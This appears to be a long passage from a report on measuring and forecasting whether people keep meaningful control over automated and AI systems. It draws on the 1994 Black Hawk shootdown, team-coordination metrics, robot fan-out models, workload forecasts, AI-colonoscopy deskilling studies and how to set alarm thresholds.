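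In Durso and colleagues' experiment, controllers working with a colleague noticed 54% of planted errors, compared with 50% for those working alone. Two independent observers, each noticing 50%, would together have noticed 75%. The experiment was too small to explain the shortfall, and the colleague may have been busy with other tasks. But Skitka, Mosier and others also found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by faulty automation.

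### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar plane was flying nearby to direct friendly aircraft and identify unknown ones. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which the US Congress's audit office reviewed the Air Force's investigation, shows that the people involved together had most of what they needed to prevent the attack.

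The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawk helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The day's flight schedule listed the helicopters only as flying "as required", with no times. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews could not hear these exchanges because they were on a different radio frequency. The pilots also tried to identify the helicopters electronically, but this failed for reasons a later Air Force analysis could not establish. Each pilot then flew past once, at a speed and distance that made it unlikely he would see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds.

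An officer on the AWACS, called the Airborne Command Element, had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required the pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. They didn't, but he knew about the intercept anyway. He testified that he had not intervened because he thought the pilots were not yet committed to an attack, and that he had no idea they would react so quickly. The Air Force's investigators concluded that the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. He thought he still had time because the pilots had not reported to him, and they could have taken his silence as consent.

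It was also unclear who was supposed to track the helicopters. According to the Wikipedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, one AWACS officer told investigators that he didn't know, and another answered, "No one is responsible." The Airborne Command Element's authority was disputed too. A former commander testified that this officer had no power to make decisions, and the investigators repeated this as fact, although the director of operations and others with more direct knowledge had contradicted him.

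About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had initially ignored an Airborne Command Element who told them to break off an engagement with a hostile aircraft, and he needed several attempts to stop them. This was a warning, because the person with authority had nearly failed to use it in time. The accident record contained no such warning, since the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident.

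In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the shootdown partly to practical drift, his term for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which causes little trouble while the units rarely depend on one another. When they suddenly have to, each expects the others to follow rules they have stopped following. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey start instead from the idea that accidents happen when control over safety is inadequate at each level of an organisation.

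Comparing what people do with what the rules say, as Snook's account suggests, would probably produce many false alarms, because practice drifts from procedure in plenty of organisations that never have an accident. An Air Force official told GAO that the shootdown had involved over 130 mistakes, some of which had presumably also happened on uneventful days. An inspector needs to find the departures from procedure that cut the person with authority off from the information they need.

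### How doubt gets lost

Before firing, the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi. "Tally two," the wingman replied. The Air Force's investigators thought the lead pilot could reasonably have taken this to mean that the wingman had also seen two Hinds. The wingman said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. (A military judge later concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, in which case the reply may have made little difference.)

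The difference between these two meanings is large. Suppose that each pilot identifies a helicopter correctly 80% of the time, and that Iraqi and friendly helicopters are equally likely. If one pilot identifies a helicopter as Iraqi, the chance that he is right is 80%. If both do so independently, it rises to:

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

If the wingman is only confirming that he can see it, the chance stays at 80%. A commander who required 90% certainty would fire in one case and hold back in the other, although the words on the radio were the same.

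People can also lose track of uncertainty when they all use the same phrase in good faith but mean different odds by it. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an analyst who had helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

A qualification is more likely to be lost when a report passes through more people. An AI system might rate a vehicle as 70% likely to be hostile, an analyst might report it as "probably hostile", and a briefing officer might call it "the hostile vehicle". If each of three people keeps the qualification 80% of the time, it reaches the decision-maker only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

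An examiner can test for this by planting a report with a known level of confidence at one end of the chain, then asking the decision-maker at the other end how certain the finding is and how many independent sources support it. If a finding planted with 70% confidence arrives with 95%, the decision-maker is not making an informed choice, even if every message arrived on time. The test measures understanding but not whether the decision-maker could act on a correct report.

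### Disturbing the team's task

In 2006, Gorman, Cooke and Winner described a test that comes closer to measuring control itself, called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). It is based on the view that a team's awareness depends on whether the right people find out about a problem and act on it together, rather than on the sum of what its members know. Members have different jobs, and a team in which everybody knew everything would waste most of its time exchanging information.

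The examiner creates a "roadblock", an unexpected disturbance that no member can resolve alone, such as a broken communication link. An observer then records who noticed the disturbance directly, who told whom, and who acted. The examiner compares this record with what the team needed to do.

To recreate the conditions of the shootdown in a simulator, for example, an examiner could add a friendly helicopter that is missing from the flight schedule. The team would have to complete five steps:

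1. A controller notices the helicopter.
2. That controller tells the colleague who is directing the fighters.
3. The colleague warns the pilots.
4. The pilots report the intercept to the officer with authority.
5. The officer stops the attack if the pilots are still going ahead.

Suppose the controllers fail to notice the helicopter, but the pilots report the intercept and the officer orders them to stop. This team completes only two of the five steps but saves the helicopter. Another team might complete the first four steps and lose the helicopter because the officer hesitates. A score based on the share of steps completed would rank the second team higher. To measure control, the examiner also has to record whether the team resolved the problem in time, and can then use the steps to find where it went wrong.

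Like planted errors, CAST covers only the problems the examiner thought of. It is also more expensive, since each disturbance occupies the whole team and is usually too dangerous to stage outside a simulator. Repeated tests may also change the team. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen reported in 2010 that teams trained with disturbances generally coped better with new ones than teams drilled in a fixed procedure. This practice is good for the team, but it makes the team's later scores a poorer guide to how teams without it would perform.

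### Who speaks to whom

Communication analysis needs no staged disturbance. A computer logs who speaks, to whom and when, and an analyst looks for changes in the pattern. One common summary is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *p* is each member's share of the messages, then:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all members)

If each member of a three-person team sends a third of the messages, each contributes ⅓ × 1.58 bits, and the entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three people. If one member sends 90% of the messages and the others send 5% each, the entropy is 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.216, or about 0.57 bits.

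A low entropy value can mean that a routine is working well, as when a navigator reads out a series of headings and two experienced colleagues acknowledge only the unusual ones. It can also mean that one person is doing most of the team's work while the others have stopped following. The value would be 0.57 in both cases. Entropy also stays the same if members swap their shares of the messages, so it doesn't show whether the person sending 90% of them is the commander or the newest recruit.

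High entropy does not prove that a team has control either. Its members may talk equally often about things unrelated to their work. Even if they discuss only their work, equal shares do not show that a particular message got through. The AWACS crew and the fighter pilots talked to each other before the shootdown, but nobody mentioned the Black Hawks. An analyst who had only the number and timing of the messages could not have noticed the omission.

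Changes within the same team are more informative than a single value, but detecting them quickly is difficult. If all three members are equally likely to send each message and the analyst looks at only three messages at a time, the messages will all come from different people just 22% of the time, and the average entropy will be about 0.96 bits instead of 1.58. A balanced team would therefore look unbalanced. Longer windows correct this, but in a team that exchanges three messages a minute, a window of 30 messages takes ten minutes to fill.

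Gorman and others have since described a way to detect significant reorganisations of a team's communication in real time during training. A sudden change may mean that the team's coordination is breaking down, or that the team has noticed a problem and is responding well, so somebody still has to find out which. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a related method, published by Gorman and colleagues in 2019, which tracks the people and machines in a simulation before, during and after a disturbance. The report describes such work as promising but calls for more research to validate it.

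### Teams with an artificial member

Cooke, Demir, Gorman and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on teams that include a machine. In these experiments, a team flies a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph ground targets. A navigator plans the route, a pilot controls the aircraft's speed and altitude, and a photographer operates the camera. A good photograph requires all three, because the navigator has to pass on the restrictions for each target, the pilot and photographer have to agree on an altitude, and the photographer has to say when the aircraft can move on.

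In a 2018 study, McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers compared 30 teams over five 40-minute missions. Ten teams had a synthetic pilot, a computer program based on a model of human thinking, which communicated with its teammates by text. Ten had an ordinary participant as pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot who asked for and supplied information at the right moments.

The teams with a synthetic pilot did about as well overall as the teams of ordinary participants, but they were less efficient at processing targets. The teams with the expert did best. A manager who saw only the overall mission scores might have concluded that replacing the human pilot had not hurt performance.

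The difference may be partly due to the messages team members sent. Demir, McNeese and Cooke reported in 2017 that teams with a synthetic pilot volunteered and requested less information than all-human teams. Teams whose members volunteered more information tended to perform better and to be more aware of the situation, which the researchers measured with roadblocks. This is a correlation, so members of good teams may have had more time to keep each other informed.

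A later analysis found that coordination was most rigid in teams with a synthetic pilot and most erratic in those with an ordinary participant as pilot. Teams with the expert as pilot, which performed best, were in between. If this holds elsewhere, a detector should flag communication that is either too regular or too irregular. Both limits would have to come from teams doing the same work, since a rhythm that suits photographing targets may not suit approving payments.

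These studies measured performance, communication and the team's response to disturbances, but not whether the people could have overruled the synthetic pilot. Recent AI agents use language models that are much more fluent than that pilot, and they might volunteer far more information, perhaps so much that their human teammates stop reading it. The finding that the pilot said too little may therefore not apply to them, but researchers could still use the methods to check whether information reaches the person who needs it.

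### Monitoring a drone team

In *Team Metrics*, van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose monitoring teams in which several people control several drones. The researchers, from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presented the idea at a NATO symposium in Amsterdam on meaningful human control in information warfare. They argue that armed forces will increasingly combine people and machines in changing groups, and will need measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness across the whole group.

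van Miltenburg and colleagues treat these measures as a way to ensure adequate oversight of the machines. That is a reasonable aim, but efficient teamwork and adequate oversight can conflict. A team that approves its drones' suggestions without discussion may be very well coordinated. Their abstract gives no results on whether any particular measure would reveal this.

### Synchrony in the body

Some researchers try to measure a team's coordination through physiological synchrony, the degree to which signals such as heart rate, sweating or brain activity rise and fall together in different people. In 2001, Henning, Boucsein and Gil had 16 pairs steer through a computer maze together. Pairs whose signals were more closely aligned tended to perform better.

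Strang, Funke and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in 2014. Pairs playing a puzzle game similar to Tetris tended to do worse when their heart rhythms and body movements were more closely linked. The tasks differed, so this is not strictly a failed replication. Partners who divide the work may do better when they are not doing the same thing at the same time. But the designer of an alarm needs to know whether high synchrony is a good or a bad sign, and the two studies' results conflict.

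Synchrony may be more useful for detecting attention. In 2020, Stuldreher, Brouwer and colleagues played listeners the same audiobook mixed with other sounds, and told some to follow the story and others to attend to the sounds. The researchers used similarities between listeners' EEGs to identify which instruction nearly every listener had received. Heart rate and skin conductance were less accurate. A similar method might one day show which control room operator has stopped following events. However, the listeners all heard the same recording, whereas team members often look at different screens.

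Synchrony need not indicate teamwork. Two strangers in different buildings who hear the same alarm will both have faster heart rates. To account for this, researchers can compare real teams with artificial ones, made by pairing people from different teams who did the same task. Only the synchrony that real teams show beyond that of the artificial teams can come from working together. Even this additional synchrony doesn't measure the team's understanding or its ability to intervene.

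### A map of control

Participants at NATO's 2021 workshop in Berlin suggested a way to bring such evidence together. An organisation would map regions of strong, medium and weak control according to three things: the organisation involved, the context, and who has authority to decide. It would then track where each decision falls on the map. An invented map for the payment agent might include these entries:

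| Organisation | Context | Who can stop a payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | Office hours | The person watching | Strong |
| Company's own team | Night shift | A manager on call | Medium |
| Outside contractor | Office hours | A manager at the company | Medium |
| Outside contractor | Night shift | A manager at the company, who is asleep | Weak |

The map is appealing because it describes situations as well as people. A payment at 3 a.m. would fall in a weak region no matter how alert the contractor is. The company could delay large payments until morning or let the contractor stop them.

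Building a reliable map would take a lot of testing. Three organisations, four contexts and three levels of authority make 36 regions. By the earlier rule of thumb, a team has to go through about 60 disturbances without a miss to show that it misses no more than 5% of problems. The whole map would therefore need about 2,160 disturbances, or 720 hours of testing if each takes 20 minutes. An organisation could save time by testing only the regions where mistakes would do the most harm, or by assuming that similar regions have similar results, but that assumption would need checking.

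Tracking decisions on the map also requires up-to-date information about who is on duty, which communication links work and who holds authority. This is hardest when several organisations are involved. NATO's summary of the Amsterdam symposium lists establishing a common operational picture across different commands as a challenge. If two commands disagree about which aircraft are in the area, they may place the same decision in different regions of the map.

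The organisation would have to base the map on what people do, because written procedures can make control look much stronger than it is. A map of northern Iraq drawn from the standing orders in April 1994 would have shown strong control. The pilots had electronic and visual checks, a radar plane was tracking aircraft, and an officer on board the radar plane could stop an attack. But pilots had ignored such an officer a week earlier, which was a reason to mark the region as weak until somebody had tested whether the next order to stop would work.

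## Predicting the loss minutes or months ahead

Sensors, planted errors and maps of control show, at best, whether people have control now. Forecasting whether they will still have it minutes or months later requires both that measurement and a model of how control changes over time.

Suppose two supervisors of the payment agent each have a 0.68 chance of correcting a given problem, and their employer requires at least 0.5. A detector would give the same reading for both. One supervisor's chance has been steady all morning, while the other's has been falling by 0.02 a minute since a second agent started sending her work. At that rate it will reach 0.5 in nine minutes, which may be long enough for a colleague to take over some of the work. If it is falling by 0.03 a minute instead, she has six minutes.

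### How long a machine can run alone

The best-known model of short-term decline comes from robotics, where researchers wanted to know how many robots one person could manage. It is based on neglect tolerance, the time before an unattended machine's expected performance falls below an agreed limit. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by this time. A robot steered by joystick has almost no neglect tolerance, while one that can drive to a marked point by itself may run for several minutes.

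In an invented example, a machine performs at 0.98 just after its operator has attended to it, and its performance then decays exponentially with a time constant of 100 minutes:

performance after *t* minutes = 0.98 × e^(−*t*/100)

If the agreed limit is 0.90, the neglect time (NT) is:

NT = 100 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 8.5 minutes

Suppose each intervention takes 1.5 minutes (the interaction time, or IT) and restores performance to 0.98. An operator who attends to *N* machines in turn leaves each one alone while serving the others, which takes (*N* − 1) × IT. That must not exceed the neglect time, so:

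*N* ≤ NT/IT + 1 = 8.5/1.5 + 1 ≈ 6.7

One person can therefore manage at most six of these machines. With six, each runs alone for 7.5 minutes and its performance drops to about 0.91. Adding a seventh would increase that time to nine minutes and lower performance to just below the limit.

Researchers call this maximum the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to calculate it, identify which mixtures of robots one person could manage, and predict how well those teams would perform. They measured neglect tolerance by giving operators a second task that competed for their attention. The predictions hold only if the robots are independent in certain respects. For example, two robots that block the same doorway will both need help at once, which the formula does not account for.

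Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it from measurements of how long a robot stays active after an instruction and how many robots one person can keep active. If robots stay active for ten minutes and one person can keep four of them active, each instruction takes about 2.5 minutes of attention, even if typing it takes ten seconds.

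All this work concerns time and attention, which are preconditions of meaningful human control. It measures whether the machines keep performing, not whether the operator would catch a dangerous mistake.

### Why the real limit is lower

The formula assumes that machines need help one after another and that the operator always knows which is next. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and Paul Mitchell examined in 2008 what happens when machines have to wait. A machine may wait while the operator works out what it has been doing, while the operator deals with another machine, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Adding this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time gives:

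*N* ≤ NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the operator in the example needs one minute to regain awareness of each machine before helping it, the limit falls from six machines to four (8.5/2.5 + 1 = 4.4). If each machine also waits a minute in a queue, the limit falls to three.

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, the prediction fell by 36%. In the example, these reductions would leave about two and four machines, respectively. A person can therefore still have too much to follow even when the automation needs less help.

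False alarms also take time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, who worked with humanoid soccer robots, object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the model assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. If false alarms take 30 seconds of the operator's time per machine in each round, the original limit of six machines falls to five.

Operators can also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. If they think it can safely run alone for 15 minutes but the true figure is 8.5, they will let it run below the limit for 6.5 minutes, even if they have plenty of free time.

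An employer should therefore treat the formula's result as a maximum, never a staffing target. The formula is most useful for ruling out plans. If a company wants one person to supervise ten of these machines, it can know before work starts that performance will fall below the limit.

### Ethical neglect tolerance

A machine can do its task well and still be about to do something its supervisors would never approve, as when a surveillance drone follows a van perfectly into a crowded market. Christopher Miller, the human-factors researcher who called for metrics of meaningful human control, proposes an ethical neglect tolerance for such cases. It replaces task performance with the likelihood that the machine will enter an ethical hazard state, a situation that people have agreed beforehand it should not enter unsupervised.

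Suppose one such state for an armed drone is being within range of civilians, and the drone has a 0.2% chance of entering it each minute. If the agreed limit is a 1% chance, the supervisor can look away for about five minutes. When each intervention takes 1.5 minutes, the basic formula allows four drones per person, even if each drone could fly and navigate alone for an hour.

The proposal's main advantage is that it makes people specify in advance which situations require a human and how much risk they will accept. They may disagree about both, and even if they agree, the calculation depends on assumptions that are more doubtful for ethical hazards than for task performance.

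With a constant 0.2% risk, the drone is as likely to meet civilians in the minute after a check as in any other minute. The original model instead assumes that an intervention restores the machine to a good state, from which it gradually declines. More frequent checks on the drone therefore don't prevent an encounter unless the supervisor also changes its route. They do shorten the time before somebody notices, which may be all that matters if the drone only watches, but doesn't help if it fires within two seconds.

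Some systems also fail abruptly. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) advise analysts looking for such risks at the design stage to ask whether performance declines gracefully near the edge of the conditions a system was designed for. Their example is a system trained by trial and error that stores what it has learned in a lookup table and cannot respond to inputs absent from its training. Such a system might work perfectly for an hour and then suddenly fail, even though a smooth curve fitted to that hour would have predicted many more hours of good performance.

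The probability itself may be impossible to estimate well. By the rule of thumb for planted errors, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.2% a minute would take about 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, without a hazard, which is feasible. Showing that it is at most one in a million a minute would take three million minutes, or nearly six years of continuous operation. Simulation can supply those minutes faster, but only with the hazards its designers thought of. An opponent could also create the hazard deliberately, so a rate from peacetime exercises might be far too low in war.

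Miller suggests tracking how far conditions have moved from the expected context instead of how much time has passed. If planners expected an empty road at night, a supervisor might leave the drone alone while the road stayed empty and return when traffic appeared. This seems better than a timer, which would interrupt the supervisor on quiet nights and might leave the drone unsupervised for five minutes on a busy market day.

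This distance is hard to measure. A child on the road changes very few pixels of a camera image, while heavy snow changes almost all of them and may be harmless. A useful measure would have to give more weight to the differences that matter morally, which again requires somebody to have thought of them. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying operators when a system reaches the edge of its expected conditions, but they warn that this edge could be difficult to detect and that how to validate such boundaries is an open research question.

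Researchers could at least compare the two methods by placing hazards in a simulator and testing whether warnings based on context bring supervisors back to the task in time more often than a timer that interrupts them equally often.

### Forecasting overload from upcoming work

Overload is easier to forecast when the work is scheduled. The simplest method divides the time upcoming tasks will take by the time available. If 45 payments are due for review in the next half hour and each takes 30 seconds, the reviewer will be busy for 22.5 of the 30 minutes, or 75% of the time. Cockpit designers have often treated 80% as the limit.

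People may begin to struggle somewhat earlier. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, participants redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets. They did worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. These figures are averages over a session, so 75% could mean a comfortable pace throughout or 20 frantic minutes followed by a rest. A useful forecast has to be based on workload over short intervals, ideally no longer than a problem takes to become irreversible.

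Air traffic managers in the United States use software that forecasts, hours ahead, how many aircraft will be in each sector of airspace and issues an alert if the number exceeds the sector's limit. The limit rises with the average time aircraft spend in the sector, and allows about 36 seconds of a controller's attention per aircraft. A sector that aircraft cross in nine minutes therefore has a limit of 15. A red alert means that flights already in the air would alone exceed the limit, and a yellow alert means that the excess depends on flights that have not yet taken off.

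This is a sensible way to show uncertainty, because a storm or a delayed departure can move the peak to another sector or another hour. But even a perfect count would not fully predict workload, because fifteen aircraft flying in parallel need much less attention than fifteen whose paths cross. Researchers have therefore tried adding measures of complexity to the count.

Forecasts can also combine upcoming demands with the person's state. In 2020, Na Du and colleagues predicted whether drivers would take over well from an automated car before it signalled them to do so. They used the traffic density, the type of situation and the length of the coming warning, along with drivers' gaze, heart rate and skin response. Their best model was 84.3% accurate. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was only 64.0%, so the model was probably much better at predicting the more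 common outcome than the rarer one. Its predictions also came only seconds ahead, too late to change the driver's workload but perhaps early enough to give a longer warning.

These forecasts work best for routine peaks because they depend on known demands. An air traffic manager can anticipate the evening rush, but AI agents don't fail on a schedule. A supervisor might also lose track of what an agent is doing during a quiet hour, when a workload forecast would indicate the least risk.

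### Losing skill over months

Over months, people lose skills they don't practise. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that performance had fallen by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. It fell more on cognitive tasks and those that required accuracy than on physical tasks and those that required speed.

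In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. This matters for human oversight because a supervisor may press the stop button as quickly as ever but be worse at recognising when to press it.

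People can also come to rely on automation without losing any skill. This matters for prediction because someone who has only stopped looking for faults may recover as soon as the automation is gone, while someone who has lost the skill needs retraining.

### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of such a decline at work comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, during which AI software marks possible polyps (growths in the bowel) on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this rate on days when the software was off.

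Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the second rate as 22.1%, apparently from an earlier report of the same study.

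Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to Healthcare in Europe. The design doesn't support so strong a description, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI in the preceding months. Anything else that changed at the same time could explain some or all of the fall.

Much besides the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the relevant examinations after introducing the AI, with and without its help, compared with 795 before. Doctors who examined 74% more patients may have been rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would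 tend to lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the association almost unchanged.

Part of the decline may have been regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre that had started highest, at 39.7%, and fell less at the two centres that had started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility.

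With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they found before they began using it, even though a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have declined more than AI could make up for, or something else may have made adenomas harder to find in all the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues favour reliance on AI as the explanation, and suggest that trials may exaggerate its benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials have already become worse from using it.

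Whatever the cause, it did not clearly affect the most important findings. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm. The study measured whether doctors noticed growths without help, which is a precondition of meaningful human control, but it did not test whether they could recognise and overrule a mistake by the AI.

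### Replies and later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that the doctors may have redirected their attention. If software reliably points out polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

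The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study. A larger study has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

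| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller decline would fit both studies.

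The studies also asked different questions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone, which would point to reliance and not to lost skill. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline confined to those. And its inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, on average, and may have learned enough in the meantime to hide a loss. (Yuichi Mori helped write both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.)

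Two other studies are reassuring but have similar weaknesses. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors over three years. Those who already detected many adenomas continued to improve without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later had better results. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

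The evidence makes a temporary decline in skill plausible in people who switch between working with and without AI. It doesn't support predictions of how much skill a particular doctor will lose by a particular date.

### Figures that might give early notice

An organisation needs a lot of data to detect a fall in people's unaided performance. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unaided examinations before the fall and 820 after it. A doctor who did 20 a week would need 41 weeks to complete the 820 after the fall. In the Polish study, each doctor performed an average of 34 unaided examinations after the AI arrived.

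A leading indicator is a figure that changes before performance does. Several candidates are already in rosters and logs:

| Figure | What a change might predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases each person handles without AI | Fading skill | People may do only the easy cases alone |
| Time since each person last dealt with a real or simulated failure | Slow or wrong responses to the next one | The last attempt may have gone badly |
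| Machines or cases per person, in the busiest 15 minutes | Overload | Some cases take much longer than others |
| Share of staff who have ever done the job without AI | Nobody able to take over | Newcomers may learn the job well with AI |
| Trend in how often each person accepts the AI's output | Growing reliance | The AI may have improved |

Practice is probably the easiest of these to monitor. US rules require pilots who carry passengers to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. This requirement identifies pilots who are out of practice without waiting for a bad landing. It doesn't measure how well they landed, or whether they can still recognise a failing instrument.

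In some places, doctors may already get little practice at colonoscopy without AI. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 doctors in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance examinations. Only a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

Changes in how people search might give even earlier notice. An experiment by Joel Troya and others found that doctors using AI moved their eyes a shorter distance over the bowel wall, which suggests that they were waiting for it to point things out. For people who approve or reject recommendations, Larwood and colleagues propose monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance. Both signs are ambiguous, but either could be a reason to test how people perform without the AI.

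Managers need to read workload and reliance figures together. In Poland, patient numbers and AI use rose in the same months, so a manager who watched only one could easily have blamed the wrong cause. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether any figure in the table predicts a later fall in detection, so the limits an organisation sets will be guesses until it compares them with its own results.

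van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This would maintain people's skills and also produce the data for a forecast. When real patients are involved, switching off the AI may mean missing polyps it would have caught, so simulation is preferable if it is realistic enough.

### Certifying people and machines in advance

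Missy Cummings goes further, arguing that the limits of human supervision prevent people from having meaningful control of weapons at the tactical level, where individual attacks unfold. She says authorities should instead certify combinations of people and machines beforehand, which in this report's terms shifts the effort from real-time control to prior control.

Her position is strongest where a forecast shows that the operator will fail, such as when a missile leaves four seconds to intervene and the fastest operator needs six. Certification would at least require someone to show beforehand that the system is acceptable without that intervention. It would also test the person and the machine together.

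The main objection to certification is that people and machines keep changing afterward. Suppose a team catches 90% of planted errors on the day it is certified, the minimum is 85%, and growing reliance on the machine lowers that rate by one percentage point a month. The team falls below the minimum after five months, with seven months left on a one-year certificate. A software update or a new operator could immediately mean that the certificate no longer reflects the team's performance.

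The way a team works can change with use, even if its software isn't updated. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller, who sometimes can't understand them quickly enough. After this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the AI, or may follow its recommendations without understanding them. The same certification could then cover either of two very different teams. Analysing the design can identify both possibilities in advance, but finding out which has occurred requires observing the team.

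*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* treats human involvement as something to plan for throughout a system's life. Certification could work the same way if each certificate stated the software version, staff, workload and conditions it covered, and lapsed when any of them changed materially. The examiners would also have to set an expiry date, which requires estimating how fast the team's control decays. They could estimate this by retesting the first teams every month and lengthening the interval only for those whose results held steady.

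## Turning an estimate into a warning

A detector usually produces a score, such as a 30% chance that the supervisor of the payment agent could no longer catch a wrong payment in time. Somebody then has to choose the threshold score at which an alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more real losses of control but also interrupts more people who are coping well.

The best threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. A response is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

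*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which gives *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Here *p* is the chance that the operator has lost control, *B* is what the response saves if that is true, and *C* is what it costs if it isn't. Suppose the response is to ask the supervisor about the last payment. If a needless question costs $1 of her time and a useful one saves $199, the company should ask whenever *p* exceeds 0.5%. If the response is to halt the agent, and a needless halt costs $100 while a useful one also saves $199, the threshold rises to about 33%. The same detector may therefore need a different threshold for each response.

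This works only if the score is a true probability, so that people have lost control in about 30 of every 100 cases that score 30%. A classifier trained in a laboratory where people were overloaded half the time may have that rate built into its scores, which would then be far too high for a workplace where overload is rarer.

### Why most alarms may be false

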